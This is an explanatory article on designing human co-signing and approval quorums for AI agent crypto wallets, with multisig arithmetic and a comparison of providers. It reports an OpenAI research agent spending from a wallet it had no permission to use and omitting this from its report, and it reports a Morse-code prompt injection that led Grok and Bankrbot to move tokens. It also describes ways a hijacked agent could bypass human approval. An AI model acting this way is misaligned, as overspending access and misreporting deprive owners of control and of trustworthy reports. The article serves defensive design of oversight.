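# Human co-signing and approval quorums for AI agent wallets

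## Wallet keys, agents and the points where a person can approve

Human co-signing means that a payment needs a person's signature as well as the signature of the AI agent that proposed it. An agent here is a program built on a language model that plans and takes actions, including payments, without a person directing each step. An approval quorum is the more general rule that a payment needs approval from at least m of n named approvers, such as two of three. Groups of people shared control of cryptocurrency this way for years before anyone gave a language model a key, and wallet makers now offer versions in which one of the approvers is software. The software makes the payments, and a person keeps a veto over some or all of the spending. The person also keeps the responsibility, as Gong (2026) observes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the legal principal behind a payment remains a human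 or an institution even when an agent carries it out.

A small company might have an agent that makes 100 payments a day to suppliers in USDC, a digital dollar. Ninety-five are for $1,000 or less, and five are for more. The agent, the owner and the bookkeeper hold one key each. The company will let the agent make the smaller payments alone but wants the owner or the bookkeeper to approve the five larger ones. Whether this works depends on where in the payment process the company requires approval, and some of the options are considerably weaker than they look.

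### What a key controls

A signing key is a secret number. The example in the ethereum.org guide *Ethereum accounts* is 64 hexadecimal characters long. Wallet software computes a public key from the signing key, then computes an address from the public key. The address works like an account number. Nobody can work backwards from the public key to the signing key. To pay, the holder uses the signing key to sign an instruction to send a certain amount to a certain address, and any computer on the network can check that the signature matches the account. A stranger can broadcast an instruction to empty the account, but the network ignores it because he can't sign it without the key.

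A valid signature is all that is needed to move the money. The funds are entries on a shared ledger, and a wallet is only a tool for managing keys and making signatures. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, Algithami (2026) therefore describes a signing key as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has it controls the money. Algithami contrasts signing keys with the keys that programs use for ordinary web services, which the issuer can restrict to certain tasks and later revoke.

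Ethereum also has accounts with no key. A smart account is a wallet that is a program on the blockchain, and its code sets what is needed to authorize a payment, such as one signature, two out of three, or one signature up to a daily limit. A smart account that requires several signatures is a multisignature wallet. A smart account's code runs only after someone with an ordinary account sends it a transaction.

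The money in the example is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer aims to keep its price at one unit of an ordinary currency. Circle, which issues USDC, commits in its *USDC Terms* to hold a dollar, or dollar assets of equal value, for every token in circulation. Only customers with a Circle Mint account can redeem tokens with Circle for dollars, so a supplier without one has to sell or spend them.

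### Why nobody can call a payment back

A signed transaction joins a pool of pending transactions until a validator, one of the computers that maintain the chain, puts it in a block. Ethereum has a slot for a new block every 12 seconds, and a block becomes final after validators have voted in two rounds of 32 slots each. Ben Edgington, who coordinates Ethereum's work on faster finality, gives the minimum wait as 768 seconds (2 × 32 × 12) and the average as 960 seconds, or 16 minutes. Attackers who finalised a conflicting history would forfeit at least a third of all the ether validators have deposited, almost 13 million ETH when he wrote.

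The payer cannot use those 16 minutes to withdraw the transaction, because it is already in a block. Occasionally the network discards a recent block, but its transactions usually go back to the pool and into a later block. Other chains have almost no wait. According to the documentation of Arc, a blockchain that Circle developed, a payment is either pending or final, and it typically goes from one to the other in less than a second.

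Circle cannot reverse or recall a USDC transfer either once it has begun, according to its user agreement. Under a separate policy on denying access, it can block an address from sending or receiving its stablecoins on every chain where it issues them, but this traps the money at the address and does not return it. Circle's terms tie this power to suspected illegality, breaches of the terms and legal orders. An honest supplier whom the agent has paid ten times over does not obviously fit any of these, so the company would have to ask the supplier for its money back.

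### What goes wrong when an agent holds the only key

If the agent can sign alone, anything that can make the agent sign can empty the account. The year 2026 has supplied several demonstrations.

The most obvious risk is error. In February an automated trader called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of a token to a user of the social network X. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that the transfer was 1,000 times the intended number of tokens and worth roughly $250,000. According to the developer's account, as reported by SolanaFloor, a software tool's name exceeded a character limit, the session crashed before the program could save its working memory, and the restarted agent still had its long-term notes but had lost track of its wallet balance. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens for about $40,000.

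Prompt injection lets an attacker misuse a wallet without stealing its key. The attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) summarises a case from May in which a Morse code message on X led two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker had apparently studied the wallet's permissions beforehand. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, a membership token in the wallet had already widened what it could transfer inside Bankr's system. For the supplier-paying agent, the obvious route for an attack is an invoice, since the agent's job is to read documents from outsiders.

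Attackers also steal keys and passwords, and some now exploit people's enthusiasm for agents to do it. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a bogus trading agent that installs malware. The malware replaces the crypto wallets in the victim's browser with counterfeits that send the passwords to the attackers.

An agent may also spend funds without permission to complete a task, even when there is no attacker and, strictly speaking, no slip. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that on 26 June an internal OpenAI research model was updating a crypto trading app and needed tokens to pay the fees on a test network. After failing to get free tokens, it spent from a funded wallet that it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real value, so the harm was negligible. But the model also left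 the spending out of its report, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026). This is a problem for any company that plans to supervise its agent by reading the agent's own reports.

### One payment from invoice to settlement

One of the five large payments is $4,200 to a packaging supplier. In this example, the company's smart account needs two of the three signatures to make it.

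The agent reads the invoice, works out the supplier's address and the amount, and drafts a transaction that instructs the USDC token program to move 4,200 tokens. A person can intervene beforehand by setting which suppliers the agent may pay, or at this point by reading the draft.

A policy engine, which is software usually run by the wallet provider, then checks the draft payment against rules before a key may sign it. MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025) lists the usual rules: caps per transaction and per day, lists of permitted contracts and tokens, limits on frequency, a dry run of the transaction, and human approval for unusual activity. People write these rules and decide the exceptions that the engine sends them.

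*Human approval for AI agent actions*, a guide from the smart account maker Safe, describes the signing process. The agent computes and signs a hash of the transaction, a short fingerprint of its exact contents, then sends the transaction and signature to a shared queue. The owner or the bookkeeper opens the queue in Safe's web or mobile app, inspects the payment and adds the second signature. If neither signs, the payment stays in the queue, so inattention at this stage delays the supplier's payment but loses no money. Safe warns that gathering approvals can take minutes or hours.

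Once the transaction has both signatures, someone must broadcast it. In Safe's setup, a human signer does this with another click, which gives them one more chance to reconsider. This isn't a reliable safeguard, because anyone who has both signatures can submit the transaction.

After the payment is broadcast, there is very little the company can do to stop it. Each transaction carries a serial number, and the network executes only one transaction per number from a given account. The sender can therefore try to replace the payment with a harmless transaction that has the same number and a higher fee. On Ethereum there may be only a dozen seconds to do this, and few bookkeepers would manage it in time. Once the payment is in a block, the company can only contact the supplier or, if there is a crime to report, Circle and the police.

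### Where the approval sits

The arrangements below differ in what happens to the money if nobody approves the payment, though the approver might see much the same screen in each, with a payee, an amount and an "Approve" button.

The weakest approval point is a prompt in the agent's own software, where the program pauses and asks before it acts. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, a tutorial unrelated to payments, builds an agent that waits for a person's approval before every change to a database. The person can roll back an approved change that turns out wrong, which isn't possible with a payment. The software that asks for approval can often reach the key too. MetaMask's *Architecture*, which documents the company's wallet for agents, describes a "bring your own wallet" mode in which the user supplies the secret phrase behind the keys through a setting on the machine.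 An agent that can run commands on that machine can probably read the phrase and sign without asking anyone. A payment can therefore skip the human if the agent's side alone fails, whether through a bug, an injected instruction, an intruder on the host computer, or an agent looking for another way to finish its task, as OpenAI's did.

An approval prompt is a much stronger safeguard when the agent doesn't hold the key, even if the prompt looks the same. *request-wallet-sign*, a small open-source tool, lets an agent open a browser page with a plain-English summary of a transaction, which the person then signs with their own wallet. The agent never holds a key, so it gains nothing by bypassing the page, though it can still request the wrong transaction.

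A rule that the wallet provider enforces is stronger than a bare prompt. The provider's system guards the key that moves the funds, and the agent has only a credential for requesting signatures. In MetaMask's server-wallet mode, the keys stay in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The service may simulate the transaction, scan it for known threats and compare it with the user's policies. If a policy requires a second factor or the scan raises a flag, the service holds the transaction until the user approves it through a phone app or by email. An attacker who has tricked the agent into a bad payment would still need that approval.

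To skip that approval, someone must get past the provider or the channel that carries the approval. The provider's code may have a fault, an insider may misuse access, or a thief may take over the login that controls the rules. Approval by email is a particular concern at a company whose agent also handles correspondence, because an agent with full access to the owner's inbox and browser might be able to approve its own request. MetaMask's 2025 design also lets the holder of the agent's credential request an export of the account key, subject to policy. If the policy allows exports, that holder can take the key and make every later payment without going through the policy engine.

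Some systems use split-key signing, also known as multi-party computation, in which several machines or people each hold a share of one key and jointly compute a signature without ever assembling the key. MetaMask considered this for agents but decided against it, mainly because a signature took 4 to 5 seconds with five machines holding shares. Whether split-key signing amounts to human approval depends on who holds the shares. If the provider's servers hold enough of them to sign, the company is still relying on the provider's rule. The provider cannot pay without the bookkeeper if every signature requires her share, although the blockchain records only a single ordinary signature and doesn't show who took part.

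The strongest arrangement is for the smart account itself to require a human's signature. The account's code checks the signatures when the transaction arrives and moves nothing on the agent's signature alone, even if the agent, its host computer or the wallet provider has been compromised. The human's key may be on a separate hardware signer, or it may be a passkey, which a phone, computer or security key holds and unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Safe recommends the layout the company uses, with the agent and two people as signers and two signatures required for a payment. It argues that nobody can then compromise the account by persuading the agent to make a malicious transaction. That is true, but an attacker could still steal a human's key as well as the agent's, find a flaw in the account's code, or induce the owner or the bookkeeper to sign something bad, which may well be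 the easiest of the three.

Two details of the setup can remove the protection without anyone noticing. The first is the account's original key. An ordinary Ethereum account can now borrow a program's code and behave like a smart account, but the original key still works, and its holder can change or clear the borrowed code with a new authorisation. If the agent holds that key, it can remove the two-signature rule on its own. The second detail is the exemption for small payments. A plain two-signature rule would hold all 100 of the day's payments for a second signature, whatever their size. Safe documents a separate setup that gives the agent a spending limit on the account's funds, and the company would need something like it for the 95 small bills. Within that limit, a hijacked agent can pay anyone the rules permit without a second signature.

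## How signature quorums make a human necessary

The company's account pays on any two of three signatures, and the agent can supply only one, so a person has to supply the other. The account doesn't distinguish between keys held by people and keys held by programs. A person is needed only because the agent can supply fewer signatures than the account requires, and a small change to either number can let the agent pay alone.

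### Inside Safe's two-of-three account

In Safe's published example, the agent creates the account with a script that supplies the agent's private key, the addresses of two human signers and a signature threshold of 2. The humans' private keys stay off the agent's machine, because an address is enough to name someone as an owner. Safe also suggests 3-of-5 and 5-of-7 versions, and in each case recommends having more signers than the threshold requires so that the account still works after someone loses a key.

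Once the agent and the bookkeeper have both signed the $4,200 payment, the account's program checks their signatures. According to Safe Foundation's documentation of the contracts behind these accounts, the program recomputes the hash from the payment it has received, checks that each signer is a current owner, validates each signature, and compares the number of valid approvals with the threshold. The signatures must be in order of the owners' addresses, which makes duplicates easy to catch, so the agent can't be counted twice. If someone changes the payee after the bookkeeper has signed, the hash changes and her signature is no longer valid.

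Adding or removing an owner, or changing the signature threshold, takes as many signatures as a payment does, so the agent can't lower the threshold to 1 by itself. But it can propose the change, and if the bookkeeper mistakes the proposal for another supplier bill and signs it, the agent can make every later payment alone. That mistake can lose the company everything in the account, rather than the amount of one bill.

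The spending limit that the company would use for its 95 small bills is a module, a separate program that the owners have authorised to move the account's funds under its own rules. According to Safe Foundation, the owners need the usual number of signatures to enable a module, but the module then pays without checking for any owner's signature. Some modules handle standing orders, and others restore access for owners who have lost their keys. A malicious module can take all the account's funds. The company's five large payments therefore need a human's signature only if no module can make them.

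### Counting the humans

Suppose that agents hold *a* of an account's keys, humans hold *h*, and a payment needs *m* signatures. Anyone trying to do without humans would collect every agent signature first. That makes *a* signatures, so at least *m* − *a* must still come from people. Every quorum therefore includes at least *j* humans only if

*m* ≥ *a* + *j*

People also need to be able to act without the agent, whether to pay a bill while it is down or to remove it after a hijacking. They can do so only if

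*h* ≥ *m*

With one agent and one required human, *m* must be at least 2 and *h* must be at least *m*. The smallest account that meets both conditions therefore has three keys.

In a 2-of-2 account shared by the agent and the owner, the agent can't pay without the owner, but the owner also can't pay or remove the agent on her own. If either key is lost, the money can't be moved.

In the company's 2-of-3 account, the owner and the bookkeeper can together pay suppliers or replace the agent's key. If the bookkeeper loses her key, the owner and the agent can still make payments and approve a new key for her. Until they do, both must sign every transaction, as in a 2-of-2 account, so the owner can't remove the agent without the agent's own signature. This is a problem if someone has hijacked the agent.

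In a 3-of-5 account with one agent and four people, every payment needs signatures from at least two humans, and any three humans can approve one without the agent. If one person loses a key, the other three can still pay without the agent. If a second person loses a key, the remaining two need the agent's signature.

The rules depend on who can use a key, whatever name is on it. If the owner saves her recovery phrase in a folder that the agent can read, her key counts as an agent key. In the 2-of-3 account, this raises *a* to 2, which equals *m*, so the agent can make every payment alone. The blockchain would still show two signatures from two different owners. In the 3-of-5 account, the same mistake raises *a* to 2, but *m* is 3, so one human is still necessary.

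Adding agents can also remove the need for a human signature. Safe's *Multi-Agent Setup* gives keys to two agents and two humans, and deliberately sets the threshold at 2 so that one agent can approve what the other proposes. Its sample code leaves the second agent's check as a comment for the developer to fill in. A company that added a second agent to its account and left the threshold at 2 would also drop the human requirement, perhaps without realising it. Raising the threshold to 3 would restore the requirement, but the two humans could then no longer act without an agent. To let humans act alone again, the company would need to add a third human key, making the account 3-of-5.

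Even a sound 2-of-3 account gives less protection against dishonest people than it appears to. Anyone who can get the agent to accept a false invoice can obtain its signature. A dishonest bookkeeper could submit an invoice from a company she controls, wait for the agent to propose the payment, and co-sign it. The account effectively requires only one of its two human signers. To require at least two people for every payment and still let people pay without the agent, the company would need at least a 3-of-4 account and a third person it trusts.

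### When a provider counts the approvals

A company can also rent a wallet from a provider whose policy engine determines which approvals are enough. The engine can check who has approved as well as how many, so the company can explicitly require a human's approval. Turnkey, a wallet infrastructure company, writes each policy as an effect (allow or deny), a condition that describes the action, and a consensus expression that describes the approvers. One of its example policies requires at least two approvers with a certain tag. A company using Turnkey could tag its owner and bookkeeper and require one tagged approver for each large payment. Adding untagged agents would not weaken this rule.

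Privy, another wallet provider, gets a similar result by letting one key quorum be a member of another. The inner quorum counts as one approval, however many keys it contains. The company could put all its agents in an inner quorum that any one of them can satisfy, then create a 2-of-3 quorum from that inner quorum, the owner and the bookkeeper. The agents together could supply only one of the two required approvals.

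For apps in which a user and a server must both approve, Privy recommends a quorum with a threshold of at least 2 that includes at least one user and one server key. With one of each, both must approve. A quorum of one user and two server keys also meets this recommendation, but at a threshold of 2, the two server keys are enough to approve a payment without the user. A user's approval is required only if the threshold is higher than the number of server keys.

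Software can also get a vote by explicit permission. DFNS, which sells wallets to institutions, holds a transaction until enough members of an approval group have voted. A service account, which is a login for software, can vote if DFNS switches the feature on and the customer names that account as an approver, and its vote counts the same as a person's. If a group consists of the owner, the bookkeeper and a service account, and needs one approval, the service account can approve every transaction alone. To require a person's approval, the customer could add a second group containing only people, because every group must reach its quorum. But one person's vote counts in every group she belongs to, so if the bookkeeper is in both groups and each needs one approval, her vote is enough for both.

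In business accounts on the crypto exchange Kraken, members can never approve their own requests, and no setting overrides this, according to Kraken's *Policies, approvals, and governance*. DFNS has the same rule by default but lets customers turn it off. The rule would suit an agent that makes all the requests, since every approval would have to come from another member, though that member could be a second agent. Kraken also has an Execute permission, whose holder can complete a request without any approval if the "Always require approval" setting is off. Turning the setting on only suspends this permission, which takes effect again as soon as the setting is turned off. An agent's login should therefore have permission only to initiate requests.

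The way policies combine can matter as much as what each one requires. Turnkey refuses almost every action unless a policy allows it, but one such policy is enough if no other policy denies the action. A forgotten policy that lets the agent sign alone would therefore defeat a newer one that requires human approval. DFNS allows every transaction unless a policy restricts it. Its restrictions accumulate, so an old permission can't cancel a new restriction, but a wallet that no policy covers has no protection.

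Each provider also leaves somebody able to change the rules or go around them.

| System | Who can change the approval rule | What can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Foundation contracts | The current owners, with the usual number of signatures | Any module the owners have enabled |
| Turnkey | Users with permission to edit policies, and the root quorum | The root quorum, whose actions skip every policy |
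| Privy | The root key quorum | The root key quorum, which can sign, rewrite policies and manage key export |
| DFNS | Whoever can edit the policy or the membership of the approving group | A change of wallet tags that takes the wallet out of the policy's scope |
| Kraken | Members with permission to manage policies, who need independent approval if the policy is locked | The Execute permission, when approval is optional |

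Turnkey gives a good reason for having a root quorum, which is that a customer who writes an overly strict policy needs a way to undo it. But by default, the root quorum is the user who created the organisation, with a threshold of 1. If the owner leaves it that way and a thief takes over her login, the thief can act without the bookkeeper's approval. In Turnkey's example of a 2-of-5 root quorum, two compromised users are enough to steal all the funds, and everyone is locked out if four users lose their credentials. Only the root quorum can change its own membership. Privy's *Update key quorum* likewise requires a quorum's members to authorise changes to it, and Privy advises a threshold above 1 for the root. There is no obvious reason to include an agent in either company's root quorum.

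Somebody may also change a rule while a payment is waiting. DFNS applies the new rule to pending requests and keeps the votes already cast, so lowering a quorum from two to one can immediately release a payment that has one vote. Kraken requires the number of approvals that applied when the member made the request. This better protects against someone trying to push a payment through, but a request can get stuck if an approver leaves. Kraken also lets customers lock a policy so that not even the account's owner can change it without another member's approval. In the small company, the owner and the bookkeeper would then both have to agree to weaken the rule.

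All these rules depend on the provider's records being accurate. In *Introducing Governance Engine*, de Lacheze-Murel acknowledges that DFNS's customers have had to trust it on this. An insider or intruder who altered the records of users, permissions and policies could in principle produce a signature the customer never authorised. DFNS's remedy is a program that customers run on their own machines. It keeps a signed fingerprint of the records, and the signing system won't sign if the approvals or the payment fail the program's checks. This seems a real improvement, but de Lacheze-Murel describes a staged rollout that starts with the records and ends with the payments. The program is also only for customers who run the signing system themselves, which a firm with one bookkeeper is unlikely to do.

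### Company approval and wallet signatures

In the company's Safe account, the bookkeeper's signature records her approval of the payment and is also one of the signatures the blockchain requires to make it. In a rented wallet, different parties often do these two jobs. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (Tacl, Koepp and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the payments company ChainIT, gives the example of a business that requires two officers to approve a transfer. Its wallet splits the signing key among several machines, with a separate threshold for how many must take part. The officers may hold no share of the key, and the machines have no legal authority to approve a payment. A properly authorised transfer needs both the officers' approval and the participation of enough machines.

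A wallet advertised as "2-of-3" may have no humans in its quorum if the provider's own servers hold all three shares. Human approval doesn't require any particular kind of cryptography. In *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, Porechna (2026) proposes a form of custody that requires approval from a set number of parties without using a threshold signature scheme, the usual form of split-key signing.

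When approval and signing are separate, the system has to ensure that the wallet signs the payment people approved. In ChainIT's design, every approver approves the same hash of the payee, amount, token and other details. The wallet computes the hash again just before signing and rejects the payment if the hashes differ. ChainIT sells this system, and Tacl and colleagues state that not every component is generally available.

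In a smart account, a person's key can also keep working after her authority to approve payments ends. If the bookkeeper resigns on Friday, she loses that authority the same day, but the account will accept her signature until two signers remove her key. Unless she signs the removal herself, the owner will need the agent's signature.

### A draft standard for human quorums

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for proving to an outsider that different people approved a payment, which none of the arrangements above does. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Schrock, of the company EMILIA Protocol, submitted it as an individual, and it has no formal standing with the IETF. The current version dates from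 6 September 2026 and expires on 10 March 2027.

An EP-QUORUM policy lists the eligible approvers with their roles and sets how many must approve. Each approver signs a statement containing a hash of the action, using a key held on their own device. The software that will perform the action then checks that every signature is valid and refers to the same action, and that every signer is on the list in the right role. By default, nobody may fill two places in the quorum or approve an action they initiated. A separate check rejects a key that appears twice under different names. If any check fails, the quorum fails. A person can also sign a refusal, which permanently blocks that authorisation.

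This suits agents better than a plain count of signatures. The agent that proposes the payment is the initiator, so it has no vote, and the company could list the owner and the bookkeeper as approvers and require one of them to sign. The company would not have to recalculate the quorum after adding an agent.

By default, the draft requires all approvals to fall within 15 minutes of the first, which limits how long an attacker has to target the remaining approvers. A company can also require the bookkeeper to approve before the owner. In the strict version of this rule, the owner signs a hash of the bookkeeper's approval, including her signature. Earlier versions of the draft left the signature out of the hash, so someone could prepare all the statements in advance and have people sign them in reverse order. Schrock fixed this in the current version but claims no formal proof for the new method.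 The times are only those written in the signed statements, so the chain shows that the owner's approval depended on the bookkeeper's, but not when either signed.

Schrock acknowledges that gaps remain. The format counts one person who has enrolled under two identities, with two keys, as two people, and it can't prevent collusion. It also produces only evidence of approval, so a payment system that doesn't check for that evidence will pay without it.

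### How many signatures to require

The counting rules set a minimum and a maximum for *m* but don't determine the best value in that range. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, model the choice for a user worried about both theft and lockout. A higher threshold makes it harder for a thief to collect enough signatures, but it also increases the risk that the user can't collect enough.

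Their model uses only the fraction *x* = *m*/*n*, the share of all the keys that must sign. Write *u* for how quickly the user's chance of having enough signatures falls as *x* rises, and *t* for how quickly the thief's chance falls. The two chances are

P(user) = 1 − (*u*/2)*x*²

P(thief) = 1 − (*t*/2)*x*²

If the user can't reach the threshold, the whole sum *V* is gone, whether or not a thief gets it. If both can reach it, they race for the money and each has an even chance. If only the user can, nothing is lost. Treating the two chances as independent, the expected loss is

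*V* × (1 − P(user)) + (*V*/2) × P(user) × P(thief)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best fraction:

*x* = √((*t* − *u*) / (*tu*))

The proof in the appendix has an extra 2 in the denominator, but the formula in the main text follows from the equations. That formula requires *t* to be larger than *u*, because otherwise a higher threshold hurts the user at least as much as the thief.

Ray and Saraswathi plot the case where *u* is 1 and *t* is 2.5. The best fraction is √(1.5/2.5) = √0.6, or about 0.77, which lies between 3-of-4 and 4-of-5. At that fraction, the user has a 70% chance of being able to sign, the thief has a 25% chance, and the expected loss is about 39% of the money. A 2-of-3 wallet would lose about 40%, so the exact choice hardly matters here. These odds are too poor for a real wallet, so the case only illustrates the shape of the trade-off. The curves also can't be right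 over their whole range, since they give the thief a probability of −25% at *x* = 1.

In the model, better security calls for a higher threshold, although someone who moves keys into a safe might expect to need fewer signatures. The safe increases *t*, so each additional required signature does more to stop a thief for the same risk of lockout.

The model is a poor fit for an agent's key because it treats all keys as interchangeable. It treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 accounts as equivalent because both require two-thirds of the keys to sign. But if an agent holds one key in each account and humans hold the rest, the 2-of-3 account needs at least one human signature and the 4-of-6 account needs at least three.

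The agent's key also fails at a different rate from the others. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance of obtaining each of three people's signatures, and that these chances are independent. The attacker gets at least two of the three about 0.03% of the time. If one person is replaced with an agent that the attacker can fool 20% of the time, the chance rises to about 0.4%, roughly 14 times as high, although the account still requires two of three signatures. Even 0.4% is probably too low, because the chances may not be independent, and an invoice that fools the agent may well fool the bookkeeper too.

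Ray and Saraswathi also recommend thresholds that fall over time in case people lose their keys. In their example, three executives share a 2-of-3 wallet that becomes 1-of-3 after a year and later passes to a single key held by someone such as the chairman. If an agent held one of the three keys, it could spend everything alone after a year. A fallback for lost keys therefore has to rely only on keys held by people, such as the chairman's.

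Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, offer a better starting point because they let each credential have its own chances of loss and theft. They prove that when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, no way of telling a user from an attacker beats a rule based only on which credentials someone presents. An *m*-of-*n* count is one of many such rules. The company could instead require the owner's signature plus either the agent's or the bookkeeper's. This would stop the bookkeeper from getting a false invoice paid with the agent's help, but it would freeze the account if the owner lost her key. Mouallem and Eyal also find that adding a few weak credentials to strong ones can cut a wallet's chance of failure by orders of magnitude if the rule uses them well, so an agent's key isn't necessarily a liability even if the agent is easily fooled.

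Weighted signatures are a simple way to make some keys count more than others. Circle lists a module for this among those available or planned for its smart accounts. A wallet might give each human's signature a weight of 3 and each agent's a weight of 1, and require a total of at least 4. A human and an agent could then make a payment, as could two humans, but three agents could not. Adding a fourth agent would bring the agents' total to 4 and let them pay without a human.

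## What passkeys, phones and hardware signers prove

A quorum protects the company only if the bookkeeper's signature really comes from the bookkeeper. A blockchain or wallet provider receives only a string of numbers that matches her public key. How much the match reveals about her depends on the device that made the signature, how the company enrolled it, and whether she could have given the key to somebody else.

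### Approving a payment with a passkey

Suppose the bookkeeper's key is a passkey and the agent has proposed the $4,200 payment. The wallet software hashes the payment and sends the hash to her phone or security key as a challenge. In an ordinary login, the challenge is a random number that stops an attacker from reusing an old signature. A challenge computed from the payment also ties the signature to one payee and one amount.

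Her browser or wallet app puts the challenge into a short record, along with the address of the site that asked for it. The device asks her to unlock the key with a touch, fingerprint, face or PIN. It then writes its own record, with one flag for whether somebody was present and another for whether the device verified the user. According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, a standard passkey signature covers

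authenticatorData ‖ SHA-256(clientData)

Here authenticatorData is the device's record, clientData is the browser's, SHA-256 is a hash function, and ‖ means that one string follows the other.

The service or smart account rebuilds this string and checks the signature against the bookkeeper's public key. It must also check that the challenge matches the payment it is about to make, and read the flags. If it ignores the verification flag, it will accept a touch alone, and anyone who picks up the bookkeeper's security key may be able to approve a payment.

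A signature that passes all these checks shows that her key signed this exact payment and that somebody touched the device, entered the PIN or matched the fingerprint, but not that she saw the payment. Most security keys have no screen, and the user just touches them when they blink. If an attacker controls her computer through the agent, the page can show a $40 stationery bill while the key signs the $4,200 payment. A phone has a screen, but the usual passkey prompt shows only the site and the account, so she still relies on the page or app that made the request for the payee and amount.

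Some services ask for a passkey only at login, which proves even less about a payment. *Security Key*, Ledger's guide to logging in with its wallets, explains that agents can't open a protected session but can use one that a person has already opened. If the bookkeeper logs in at nine and leaves the browser open, an agent with access to it might approve a payment at eleven. The bookkeeper's company should therefore choose a provider that asks for the passkey again at every approval.

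### How Ethereum checks a passkey

Ordinary Ethereum accounts base their signatures on an elliptic curve called secp256k1, while most passkeys use a different curve, secp256r1, also known as P-256. A smart account could always check a P-256 signature by doing the arithmetic in its own code, but this was expensive.

The current standard, *EIP-7951*, adds a built-in P-256 check to Ethereum at the address 0x100. Each check costs 3,450 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, compared with 21,000 for a plain transfer of ether. The check went live with the Fusaka upgrade on 3 December 2025, according to Ethereum's site for institutions. Its presence on the main network is also confirmed on the discussion page for its predecessor, *EIP-7212*. Several cheaper networks built on Ethereum already had the earlier version, RIP-7212, including Base, which activated it in July 2024 according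 to its documentation. EIP-7951 keeps the same interface and fixes bugs, including a missing check for a special point on the curve that could produce undefined results.

The built-in check tests whether a signature matches a hash and a public key. It doesn't show whether the key is in a phone or in a file on the agent's server, so the company has to make sure that the right public key is added to the account. If the agent's script sets up the account, as in Safe's example, a hijacked agent could list an address of its own as a human signer's. Before funding the account, the owner should compare the listed signers with the ones on her own and the bookkeeper's devices, using a computer that the agent can't reach.

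### A touch for every action: YubiKey 5.8

Yubico released version 5.8 of the software in its YubiKey security keys on 21 July 2026. An article on the website of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkey standards, describes the release as a move from approving logins to approving individual actions, including those of AI agents.

The main new feature is previewSign, an extension that signs exactly the bytes it receives, without the two records that surround an ordinary passkey challenge. Any system that accepts P-256 signatures can check the signature. At setup, the user touches the YubiKey once, and it produces a public seed. A server can compute any number of new public keys from the seed, each with a ticket, without contacting the YubiKey again. To get a signature, software sends the bytes and the ticket to the YubiKey, and the user touches the device. The YubiKey then builds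 the matching private key, signs the bytes with it, and discards it.

Requiring a touch for each signature improves on a login because a hijacked agent can't use one touch to approve a hundred payments. But a touch doesn't identify anyone, and the YubiKey has no screen, so the agent could replace the payment that the bookkeeper thinks she is approving. The FIDO Alliance's article therefore goes too far in describing the result as proof that a specific human consciously authorised a specific action.

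Signing bare bytes also leaves the presence and verification flags out of the signature, so a verifier needs other evidence that the key is in a YubiKey. Another side effect is that nobody can tell from two derived public keys that they came from the same device. This protects privacy, but one person with one YubiKey could fill two places in a quorum.

PreviewSign isn't ready for the company to build on yet. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* marks the extension as preview only, and Yubico warns on its developer pages that the algorithm will change and that nobody should use it in production. Yubico recommends PIV, the key's smart-card function, for signing today in *YubiKey 5.8 Early Access*. Version 5.8 also supports Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard in which the browser displays the payee and amount and includes them in the signed data. That helps if the browser displays the true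 payee and amount, but a browser under the agent's control may not.

### Ledger's hardware signers and Agent Intent

A hardware signer has its own screen. When a computer sends a transaction to a Ledger signer, the device decodes it. According to Ledger's *Signing transactions and messages*, the first page shows the network and the type of operation, such as a transfer or a swap, and the user can reject the transaction there. Otherwise, she reviews the details and confirms on the device. A secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that holds the key, signs the transaction.

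If the device works properly, the signature shows that somebody confirmed a payment shown on the screen, but not that the text was complete or that the person understood it. The device must also sign what it displayed. In August 2026 Ledger dealt with a flaw in its Ethereum app that weakened this link between display and signature. Faridi (2026), in *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger Addresses Ethereum App Signing Flaw*, reports that a malicious application could send competing commands while the user was reviewing a transaction.

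Ledger's Agent Intent tool lets an agent propose transactions for a person to sign this way. Tessl's *wallet-cli-usage*, a registry copy of Ledger's instructions for agents, describes the process. The agent creates a key pair on its own machine, produces an enrolment link, and waits up to 30 minutes by default for the owner to approve. The new key identifies the agent but can't move money. The agent can then propose payments on Ethereum and Solana, and swaps on Ethereum. Each proposal stays in a queue until the owner reviews it on her signer. The agent can check whether she has signed and can withdraw the proposal before she does, but it never broadcasts a transaction.

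The owner's signature alone moves the money, so this isn't quite co-signing. She would also have to confirm all 100 payments a day on her device, which would be awkward for the company. She could instead use her Ledger as one of the three keys in the Safe account and leave the 95 small payments to the spending-limit module.

Ledger's planned Agent Policies would suit the company better. They would let an agent act within limits such as a daily budget and send anything else to a person. Ledger's *Securing Your Agents With A Hardware Root of Trust* (2026) announced them in April, with release due in the third quarter alongside Agent Intent. The roadmap also included instruction files for coding agents, a command-line wallet and hardware-based agent identities in the second quarter, and Proof of Human, a way to show that a real and unique person is behind an agent, in the fourth.

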